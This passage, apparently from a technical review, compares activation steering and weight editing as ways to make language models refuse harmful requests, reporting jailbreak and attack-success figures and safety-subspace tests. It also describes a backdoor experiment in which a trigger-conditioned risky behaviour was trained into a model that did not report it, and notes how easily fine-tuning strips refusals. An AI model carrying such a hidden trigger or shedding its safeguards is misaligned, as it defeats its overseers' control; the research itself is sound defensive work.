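Here v is the refusal vector. The switch is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and its component along c is on the harmful side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The check can happen in an early layer, such as layer 7 in the model Hermes 2 Pro, and the steering in later ones. Once the condition holds, the model adds v at every later step of the answer.

They tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

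| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had gone through much more safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. However, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions rather than alarming-sounding ones like those in XSTest, so this was an easy test of over-refusal.

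An operator can also combine conditions into rules, such as refusing anything that is either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes the model answer only one kind of question, such as health questions, and refuse everything else, including topics the researchers didn't use to compute the vectors. This works best when the permitted topic is very different from the others. Rules that add refusals for some topics and remove them for others are less reliable, because the two changes can conflict.

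Sheng and colleagues replace the switch with a matrix. AlphaSteer computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should turn the activation of a harmless prompt into zero and that of a harmful prompt into the refusal vector r. For the first goal, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts and find their *null space*, the directions in which these activations are all close to zero. They build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation lying in those directions, and set Δ = MP. They then choose the matrix M by least squares, so that MP maps the activations of harmful prompts as close as possible to r. This least-squares problem has a closed-form solution, so the method needs no gradient training.

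In the two-entry example, suppose that harmless activations always have the form (a, 0). The null space is then the second axis, and P turns (a, b) into (0, b). If a typical harmful activation is (3, 2), P reduces it to (0, 2), and M doubles that to produce r = (0, 4). P turns a harmless activation such as (5, 0) into (0, 0), so steering doesn't change it at any strength. Real harmless activations don't fit this form exactly, so Sheng and colleagues count a direction as part of the null space if the harmless activations are small along it.

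They tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

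AlphaSteer did about as well on the other two models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of jailbreaks resisted rose from 20.6% to 97.3%, while the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 97.2% to 95.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, resistance rose from 24.7% to 98.2%, and safe answers fell from 82.0% to 79.2%. These results are much better than one would expect from the objection. The weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of the attacks that hide a request in a cipher still worked. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or larger models.

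CAST's score of zero in mathematics on all three models probably had more to do with the threshold than with conditional steering. Sheng and colleagues think the switch mistook mathematics problems for malicious prompts. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) used CAST against toxic language and found settings that kept general knowledge scores within two points of the original on all three of their models. But a switch can evidently fail badly on types of prompt that nobody used to set it, so an operator would need to test it on a wide range of ordinary requests.

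Their own method makes the decision separately for each token and allows values between on and off. In each layer, a small classifier estimates the probability p that the current activation is of the unwanted kind, and the model mixes the two versions in that proportion:

h′ = (1 − p)h + p·(steered h)

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. On Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive activation addition alone reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding the classifiers reduced it to 9.8%, with nearly the same loss of general knowledge. AlphaSteer reduced toxicity to 16.3%. The researchers attribute its weaker result to its large matrix, which has too many entries to fit reliably to so few examples. Their experiments measured toxicity, not refusal, so they don't show which method is better at stopping jailbreaks.

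The right steering strength, α, also differs between inputs, so Vogels and colleagues choose it separately at each layer and token. They record activations from prompts that already produce the wanted behavior and define a range that contains 95% of them, using a distance that accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. They then use the largest α that puts the steered activation within this range. If no α does, they use the one that brings it closest. Both cases require only solving a quadratic equation, so the calculation is fast.

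In free writing on six models, this method scored between 0.43 and 0.64 on average, where 1 means steering corrected every answer that lacked the intended behavior. Contrastive activation addition at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.26 to 0.41, though its text was slightly more fluent. A third method, which sets a floor, sometimes produced gibberish. These results cover control and coherence, but Vogels and colleagues give no main result for over-refusal. Their refusal experiment pushed models toward answering, so its scores are not evidence of greater safety.

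Other variants are appearing quickly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes one that steers the model first toward a refusal and then toward a constructive alternative, in line with the move away from flat refusals.

### Combining several directions

Safety is more than refusal, and a single direction may be too crude for it. Han and colleagues start with five directions, for fairness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. For each new task, they look for the best combination:

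h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

This leaves only five numbers to find, instead of the thousands in a new direction. Han and colleagues search for them using only 12 examples and Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. When they score a combination, they penalize spoiling a right answer much more than they reward improving a wrong one.

The table shows scores before and after steering, on one benchmark each for refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and bias.

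| Model | Refusal | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.5 → 91.8 | 72.6 → 84.3 | 64.6 → 70.5 | 69.2 → 71.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.5 → 88.5 | 62.7 → 65.9 | 70.8 → 71.7 | 84.4 → 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 49.7 → 79.2 | 82.0 → 84.7 | 46.2 → 54.0 | 48.6 → 51.8 |

The combination raised all twelve scores. Contrastive activation addition was much less consistent, and reduced the refusal score on Qwen from 80.5 to 61.3. But the combination was not always best. On Mistral, the best single direction did better against both sycophancy and hallucination, and on Llama, instructions in the prompt raised the refusal score to 93.0 without any steering.

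The best combination for reducing bias relied most on the honesty direction and turned the fairness direction down, so the directions are not independent controls that an operator can set by their names. The combination for refusal also lowered accuracy on tests of English grammar by an average of 4.5 points, though the one for bias raised it slightly. None of the four safety benchmarks was designed to detect refusals of harmless requests.

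### Running a steered model

The practical objection is that companies serve language models with heavily optimized software that is not designed for changing activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an add-on for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and reports that the standard version prevents most steering methods from working. One reason is that vLLM processes tokens from many customers' requests together, so steering one request requires tracking which tokens belong to it. *vllm lens* describes a plugin that does this. Custom code can also rule out some of the usual optimizations. For example, the setup in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) has to turn off CUDA graphs, which save time by replaying recorded sequences of GPU operations. That code only reads activations, but steering through the same kind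 of hook would presumably also require turning them off.

According to *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), a fixed vector adds almost no computation per token, although each new concept needs its own preparation. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) show that software can mostly achieve this efficiency in practice. They built steering into vLLM and measured its speed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With many requests at once and steering in every layer, the system produced 12% fewer tokens per second than unsteered vLLM on short outputs and 6% fewer on long ones. Using three vectors at once reduced speed by 19% and 9%, respectively. A popular older steering library was 22 times slower than EasySteer on the long outputs.

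The slowdown was worse for single requests, at 21% for short outputs with one vector and 34% with three. It may be smaller on large models, where each layer does far more computation besides steering. Very large models have to run across several GPUs, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to steer them there without running the model a second time or discarding the stored results for earlier tokens. Serving steered models is therefore an engineering problem that is getting easier, though weight edits avoid it.

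The objection that copied weights come without the steering is harder to answer. It hardly matters for a hosted model, since customers never handle the weights or the code around them, but it is correct for a model that anyone can download. A weight edit takes at least some work to undo, though perhaps not much, given how easily fine-tuning removes ordinary refusals. Ostermann and colleagues themselves regard steering as one component of a system that also needs monitoring and verification, which only the model's operator can provide. A developer who wants the effect of steering in a downloadable model has to write it into the weights.

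## The case that the two are partly the same operation

It is possible to write steering into the weights because a layer's output depends on its parameters in a simple way. The layer computes h = Wx + b. Changing W by ΔW and b by Δb gives

h′ = (W + ΔW)x + (b + Δb)

which is the old output plus

Δh = ΔWx + Δb

Steering also adds a term to h. If that term has the form ΔWx + Δb, the steered layer passes the same values to later layers as an edited one would, apart from rounding, so the model gives the same answers.

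Xu and colleagues use this formula to compare three methods, and find that all three trade control against coherence in much the same way as their strength increases. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | Δh | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit of the layer | W and b | ΔWx + Δb | 16.8 million |
| LoRA of rank 8 | W | BAx | 65,536 |
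| Steering vector | b | Δb | 4,096 |

Only the steering vector adds the same amount for every input. But this table leaves out scaling, which corresponds to a change in W.

### A worked example

Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), let b be zero, and let the direction be d = (1, 0). The input (1, 1) gives h = (3, 3). To amplify d by half, one adds half of the component of h along d:

h′ = h + 0.5(h·d)d = (4.5, 3)

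Glass and colleagues show how to move this step into the weights. Since h = Wx, the steered output is

h′ = Wx + 0.5·ddᵀWx = (W + 0.5·ddᵀW)x

The matrix ddᵀW keeps the first row of W and replaces the second with zeros. Adding half of it to W gives a matrix with rows (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), which also turns (1, 1) into (4.5, 3). The change has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA adapter could represent it.

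Now take the input (1, −2), whose output (0, −6) has no component along d.

| Input | Original output | d amplified in the activation | d amplified in W | Constant offset of 0.5d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (4.5, 3) | (4.5, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| (1, −2) | (0, −6) | (0, −6) | (0, −6) | (0.5, −6) |

Amplification has no effect on the second input in either place, because half of zero is zero, but the constant offset still has one. The offset has to go into b. No change to W could replace it for every input, because ΔW changes the outputs for x and −x by opposite amounts, while the offset changes both by the same amount.

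### Models without a bias

Xu and colleagues accordingly treat a steering vector as a change to the bias. Glass and colleagues, however, write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". Both are right, because a layer can absorb the vector into its bias only if it has one, and many current models have no bias in the relevant layers. In Hugging Face's widely used software library, *configuration_llama.py* leaves biases out of the attention and MLP matrices of Llama models by default. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, notes that the practice varies, and that a model family may drop the biases from its large matrices but keep learned offsets elsewhere.

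A developer can get around this by adding a bias. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes an early method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) in a direction associated with true answers. In each layer, these shifts combine into a single constant vector, so the researchers gave a formula for storing it as the bias of the layer's output matrix, and released a Llama 2 model edited this way. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the older LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. The edited model needs no steering code, but the software that loads it must support the extra bias.

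### Which steering operations fit

Scaling the residual stream poses a different problem. The stream is a sum, so adding a constant to a layer's output also adds it to the stream at that point, but scaling the stream means scaling everything earlier layers wrote to it as well. Those earlier contributions arrive by plain addition along the skip connection, which has no matrix to edit. Zhu and Khalili (2026) conclude in *WAQS* that an input-dependent change to the stream itself generally has to happen at run time. If the activation comes directly out of a linear layer, however, a developer can write the change into that layer exactly.

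This works only if the steering is *affine*, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. The edited parameters are then

W_new = MW

b_new = Mb + c

Adding a vector, scaling, and applying AlphaSteer's matrix are all affine operations. Setting a floor is not, because it treats values below the threshold differently from those above it. For the same reason, the switch in conditional activation steering cannot become part of a weight matrix, and neither can the classifiers that set the steering strength for each token. Much of the steering designed to leave harmless requests unaffected therefore falls outside the overlap between steering and weight editing.

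Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic function to score how strongly an activation expresses a concept, then push the activation along the gradient of that score, the direction that raises it fastest. The gradient of a quadratic function is affine, so the push can vary with the input and still be folded into the weights. They also prove that for any smooth score more complicated than a quadratic, pushing along the gradient requires extra computation at run time.

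In one experiment on Llama-2-7B, they separated the two parts of the formula by replacing the varying push with its average over the training examples, which leaves only a constant offset. A score that combines truthfulness and informativeness fell from 20.4% to 13.5%, so most of the method's effect evidently came from varying the push with the input. The practical gain is smaller, though, because an ordinary difference-in-means vector scored 18.8%. Against three automated jailbreak methods, the attack success rates were 9%, 4% and 1% with the quadratic method and 10%, 7.8% and 1% with difference in means.

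Affine changes also differ in how much they disturb the activations. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that subtracting the component along the difference in means is the smallest affine change that removes all linear correlation with a concept, provided that the activations average to zero and vary equally in every direction. Real activations rarely meet those conditions, so the paper also derives more general formulas that account for the actual averages and correlations. These changes can be folded into a layer's weights too.

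### What training finds by itself

The algebra shows that an edit and a steering vector can have the same effect, but not that training would find such an edit. Wang, Engels and colleagues examined what LoRA adapters had learned in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks in which the model must infer something the training data never states. In one task, the model learns to pick the risky option in a series of invented choices, and the test is whether it then describes itself as a risk-taker.

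The researchers placed an adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used roughly one of its 64 available directions. When Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector directly, it did as well as LoRA or better on every task except one, where both did poorly.

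Although LoRA changes only W, it can in effect supply an offset if the inputs that reach a layer have a component in common, because ΔW can turn that component into a nearly constant output. This is consistent with the worked example, since LoRA still cannot supply an offset for every possible input.

Both methods did poorly on the task involving a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger in the prompt. The model learned to choose risky options if the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Neither method taught it to report that it had a backdoor, but both taught it the behavior almost perfectly, even though the steering vector was the same for every prompt. A constant change in one layer can therefore have a conditional effect on the answer, because the later layers are nonlinear and combine the vector with information from the prompt.

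*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports similar results for mathematics. Reinforcement learning that trained only steering vectors improved models about as much as full fine-tuning in nearly all cases, and LoRA usually closed any remaining gap. None of these experiments tested refusal, so they show that much fine-tuning resembles steering, but not that safety training does.

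### Small changes to an MLP

So far the comparison has been within one linear layer. An MLP has two, with a nonlinear function φ between them, so steering its input is no longer exactly the same as editing its weights. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how close the two come when the changes are small. A simple MLP computes

y = W₂φ(W₁x)

Let m = φ(W₁x) be the vector in the middle, and let s hold the slope of φ at each of its entries. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. If one ignores products of small changes, which is what "first-order" means here, steering the input by Δx changes the output by

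Δy ≈ W₂[s ⊙ (W₁Δx)]

and editing the two matrices changes it by

Δy ≈ W₂[s ⊙ (ΔW₁x)] + ΔW₂m

The bracketed parts match if W₁Δx equals ΔW₁x. This isn't always possible, because the up-projection's output has more dimensions than its input, so there are some changes ΔW₁x that no Δx can produce. Even when the bracketed parts match, the term ΔW₂m remains. It comes from editing the MLP's output matrix, and steering the input produces no similar term. Most recent models use a gated MLP with a third matrix, but the same term remains there.

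Steering the MLP's output instead removes the problem, since a vector added directly to y can include the missing term. Adila and colleagues steer after the whole block, once the MLP's output has joined the stream. Because the stream is a sum, the two places would be equivalent if the added vector could be anything. But the steering rule computes the vector from the activation at the place where it acts. Right after the MLP, the vector depends only on the MLP's output, while after the block it also depends on the attention layer and everything that came before. In a Llama model, the MLP's output made up 40% to 70% of the size of the block's total output, depending on the layer.

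If the MLP outputs zero for every input, a steering rule that depends only on that output must add the same vector each time, whereas the vector added by a rule that depends on the whole residual stream can still vary with the prompt. However, steering after the block cannot always reproduce steering after the MLP. It can do so exactly if the MLP's outputs and the rest of the stream lie in separate subspaces, and otherwise only approximately.

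Adila and colleagues trained a linear rule of this kind in every layer. Like LoRA, it uses two thin matrices, but it applies them to the activation:

h′ = h + BAh

They compared it with full fine-tuning on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and following long expressions. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. ReFT is an earlier method that also trains low-rank changes to the stream.

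| Model | LoRA (0.41–0.45% of parameters) | ReFT (0.04%) | Steering after the block (0.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

Steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. When the researchers trained only a constant vector in each layer (the Δb part of the formula), the average loss ranged from 1.7 to 4.7 points across four models. A nonlinear version of the rule did little better than the linear one on models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, which suggests the first-order analysis is a reasonable guide.

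These results support the equivalence better than they support the choice of site. ReFT also acted on the stream in every layer, so the large gap between it and the new method must come from something else, such as the restrictions ReFT places on its matrices or the tokens at which it acts. Adila and colleagues say that they have not fully separated where to steer from how to steer. They also fit their rule by gradient descent on thousands of examples, which is very different from subtracting two averages. They ran no safety tests.

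Embedded steering also faces a problem, because steering imitates fine-tuning best after the skip connection, where Zhu and Khalili find no matrix that can hold an input-dependent change.

### What each can do that the other cannot

The two methods are only partly the same, also because of the skip connection. Adila and colleagues prove this for a simplified block that outputs x + W₂F(x), where F(x) is the features the MLP computes. Editing W₂ changes only the second term, while steering the block's output with a matrix changes both terms together.

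A block with a single number shows how this works. Let F(x) be ReLU(x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and let W₂ be 1.

| Input x | Original: x + ReLU(x) | Edited: x + 3ReLU(x) | Steered: 2(x + ReLU(x)) | Both: 2x + ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

No edit to W₂ can change the output for x = −1, because ReLU is zero there. Steering can change it, but then the output for x = 1 is always −2 times as large. So neither method can produce 3 and −2. Together they can, by halving W₂ and then doubling the block's output. The same reasoning works for vectors, where a combination of the two can produce almost any mixture of x and F(x). (The published proof inverts the wrong matrix in its last step, but the result holds once this is corrected.)

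The proof assumes that F stays fixed. Full fine-tuning also changes the weights inside F and in the attention layers, so a real model has more ways to adapt than this block does.

Adila and colleagues found that training both methods at once barely helped, because LoRA and the steering rule learned nearly the same directions early in training. They then restricted the steering rule to directions perpendicular to those LoRA was using, and report that this beat either method alone by up to 3.8 points. That figure seems to come from Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Over nine combinations of model and test, joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, tied once and lost three times, once by 5 points. The proof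 that the two methods can express different things is sound, but on these tasks combining them improved accuracy very little, if at all, over rank-16 LoRA.

### Editing first, then steering

Combining the methods has a better record in safety, in an older experiment that trains neither part jointly. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, apply a weight edit and then steer the edited model:

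1. Train a harmful copy of the aligned model, as for RESTA, and compute its task vector.
2. Keep the 10% of its entries that are largest in size, set the rest to zero, and subtract a multiple of the result from the target model.
3. Run the edited model on about 30 harmful questions, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and find the main direction of the differences in activations.
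4. Add that direction in every layer and at every token, then rescale each activation to its original length.

The rescaling depends on the activation, so it is not affine, which means the steering stage cannot become part of the weights. The finished system is an edited model that still needs extra code to apply the steering.

Hazra and colleagues also tested each stage separately. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, which they did not use to build either stage.

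| Model | Original | Weight edit only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 19.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.0% | 39.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| WizardMath | 79.6% | 51.4% | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% | 62.1% | 88.1% | 51.5% |

The weight edit reduced attack success more than steering did on every model, especially the last three, which other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics or code. Using both stages always worked best, and better than expected if each stage independently blocked a fixed share of attacks. On Llama 2, the edit alone left 65% of the original attack success rate and steering alone left 74%. Multiplying these gives 48%, or a rate of about 9.5%, but the actual rate was 6.2%.

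In WizardMath, steering alone did not change the attack success rate on AdvBench, and it raised the rate on another set of harmful questions from 63% to 68%. After the weight edit, however, adding steering lowered the AdvBench rate from 51.4% to 37.7%. Perhaps fine-tuning had reduced the difference between safe and harmful answers in the model's activations, and the edit restored enough of it for step 3 to find a useful direction. Hazra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

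Trimming the task vector mattered for the two general chat models. Without it, the edit alone raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 19.8% to 21.7%. Trimming made almost no difference on WizardMath.

The combination reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 45.6% for Llama 2 and from 62.0% to 60.1% for Mistral, and the weight edit caused nearly all of the decline. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama 2 and rose slightly for Mistral, from 5.2% to 5.7%. It is unusual for a safety method to halve wrongful refusals, as this one did for Llama 2, but Hazra and colleagues measured refusals only with both stages in place, so it is unclear which stage caused the drop.

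## Whether safety corresponds to a linear direction or subspace

Both approaches assume that safety lies along a direction, or a small set of directions, in the weights or the activations. Researchers call this assumption linearity, but the word covers at least four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For a behavior and a direction u in the activations, they are:

- *reading*: h·u is higher when the behavior is present than when it is absent
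- *moving*: adding a multiple of u makes the behavior more likely
- *proportion*: twice the multiple has twice the effect
- *isolation*: u, or a small subspace containing it, carries all the information about the behavior and nothing else

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) formalizes the isolation claim that one linear subspace holds everything about a concept and the perpendicular directions hold the rest. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) summarizes theoretical work that connects the different senses of the hypothesis, but the connection depends on replacing the ordinary dot product with a specially chosen one.

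The same claims apply to weights, with a safety vector in place of u. Reading then means examining a change in the weights to determine whether it made the model less safe.

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a conversation through h·u | Reading |
| Adding a fixed vector to every activation | Moving |
| Steering only when a condition holds | Reading and moving |
| Adding a safety vector to the weights | Moving, and enough isolation to spare the customer's task |
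| Keeping or removing only the part of a weight change that lies in a "safety subspace" | Isolation |

Proportion is convenient but not essential, since developers find the right strength by trial and error anyway.

### Reading and moving favor different directions

Suppose that activations for true statements exceed those for false ones by (1, 1) on average, and that within each group the two entries vary independently, with variances 4 and 1. The direction that best tells the groups apart is (1, 4), because it gives less weight to the noisy first entry. But pushing an activation along (1, 4) changes the second entry four times as much as the first, whereas true and false statements differ equally in both entries on average.

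If r is the difference in means and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, the best direction for reading is Σ⁻¹r under standard assumptions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between roughly this one and r on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each direction so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best direction for steering was closer to r than the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

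The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not carry over to refusal.

### Why adding task vectors can work

A network's output is not linear in its weights, so it is not obvious why adding task vectors works. One early explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so the network stays close to the linear approximation described earlier, in which the effects of two task vectors add up.

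Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this in 2023 on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned a model separately on eight image classification tasks and added the eight task vectors to the original. On one of the smaller models, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. With the same vectors in the straight-line approximation, accuracy reached only 57.1%. The linear part accounted for about 9 of the 23 points gained, so the explanation fails as stated.

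They proposed a different condition, *weight disentanglement*. Each task vector should change the model's output on its own task's inputs and nowhere else:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for every input x from task 1

This condition is a form of isolation. It doesn't require effects to be proportional to the multipliers, so doubling α₁ could have any effect on task 1. CLIP nearly met the condition close to its original weights, but interference grew once the multipliers exceeded 1. The property seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, fine-tuning still reached 48.5% on single tasks, but the sum of the vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model.

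Training the straight-line approximation directly gave vectors that interfered less, and their sum reached 76.5%. The advantage was smaller on the largest CLIP model, at 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues later built EnchTable on this result.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the straight-line approximation to prove that disentanglement holds if different tasks rely on different internal features. For example, suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is linear in the weights, and a training step on an input moves the weights along that input. If harmful requests look like (0, 1) and the customer's questions look like (1, 0), safety training changes only w₂, and the answers to the customer stay the same. If harmful requests look like (1, 1) instead, safety training also changes w₁, which changes every answer to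 the customer.

Liu and colleagues find that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular and take this as a sign of specialization, but random columns would be nearly perpendicular too. They also accept that real tasks often share features. Safety is probably hard to separate from other tasks, since a harmful request for code is both a coding request and a harmful one, whereas cars and satellite photographs, two of the CLIP tasks, have little in common. Training on harmful prompts also strongly affects harmless prompts that resemble them, as described earlier, which suggests shared features.

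### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether alignment occupies its own subspace, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the leading singular directions of the difference between the aligned and base weights as the columns of a matrix U. As in LSSF, multiplying a later weight change by UUᵀ keeps only the part inside this *alignment subspace*, while multiplying by I − UUᵀ keeps the rest.

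They then fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. The subspace captured no larger a share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one, although a subspace specific to safety should. For both updates, the share of the squared norm inside the subspace was about what a random subspace of the same dimension would capture. This measure therefore does not distinguish harmful training from useful training. However, it ignores sign, and a signed comparison with a safety vector might do better.

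The effects on behavior were less uniform. The table shows Ponkshe and colleagues' results from keeping only half of the directions, either the leading half of the alignment subspace or a random half. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics after the useful training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, of answers to AdvBench requests after the harmful training.

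| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Leading half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → after | Leading half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
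| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The leading directions carried more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions whatever it is learning, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

Their own figures suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, that there may be a modest link to safety on top of the general sensitivity. On Llama-2 7B, the leading half preserved 52% of the added harmfulness and 60% of the gain in mathematics, while the random half preserved 25% and 50%. On four of the five models, choosing the leading directions over random ones made one and a half to three times as much difference to harmfulness as to mathematics. However, the accuracies are given in whole percentages, so some of these gaps depend on a difference of one percentage point.

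Even so, the link seems too weak to use. In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics problems, then tried to remove the harm by projection. The mixture raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Projection with half of the alignment directions brought these down to 25% and 2.15, and projection with half of a random set gave the same results. (The paper describes removing the leading alignment directions, but the columns of its table seem to give the share kept. At one half, the amount is the same either way.) On Qwen-2.5 7B, both gave 75% accuracy, and the random set left the model less harmful, at 1.48 against 1.60. Shrinking the update helped, but using the alignment subspace to choose what to remove worked no better than choosing at random.

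Neither a general loss of ability nor blanket refusal explains these results. The two smaller Qwen models kept nearly the same MMLU scores and refused only 3% to 6% of harmless XSTest prompts.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Safety might still live in some other subspace, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly. They took the leading directions of each update, enough to cover a set share of its squared size, and computed

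overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / (the smaller of the two dimensions)

where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the two sets of directions, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. In a space of 100 dimensions, two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, while two random planes score 0.02 on average.

All the updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. If the harmful and alignment updates acted on a common safety subspace, those two should have overlapped most. In models that Ponkshe and colleagues had tuned only for safety, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update. The pattern was the same in every layer and after preference optimization. Some of the overlap may reflect the training recipe, because the useful and harmful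 updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same short recipe, while a company had produced the alignment update by a much longer process.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar test on activations, comparing the leading directions produced by 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. In some cases, the directions for one harmful set overlapped more with those for the mathematics problems than with those for the other harmful set. From these tests, they conclude that safety is not linearly separable in either weight space or activation space.

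A linear direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when the leading subspaces of their activations overlap completely. Suppose that harmful prompts give activations of the form (±10, ±10, 1) and harmless ones (±10, ±10, −1), with every combination of signs equally common. The first two directions hold 99.5% of the squared length in both groups, so the leading subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1. Yet the third entry separates the groups perfectly, and it could also control refusal. The overlap measure also ignores where activations lie along a shared direction, since a group at 10 and a group at −10 span the same line.

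*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) gives direct evidence that safety can be read linearly. It plots Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations along their two main directions and finds a linear separation for safety. Adding a bottleneck to the model removed that separation but preserved the ones for truthfulness and emotion. Whether safety can be read linearly therefore depends on the particular trained model, and a developer can apparently train this property away.

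The argument about small directions also limits the conclusion about weights, though less severely, because the projection experiments measured behavior as well as size. The experiments tested only blocks of leading or random directions, each containing at least 1% of the total, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096. They could have missed a single minor direction with a large effect on refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that steering finds directions with strong local control over refusal. They say they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone, on which several projection-based defenses depend.

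### Other searches for a safe region

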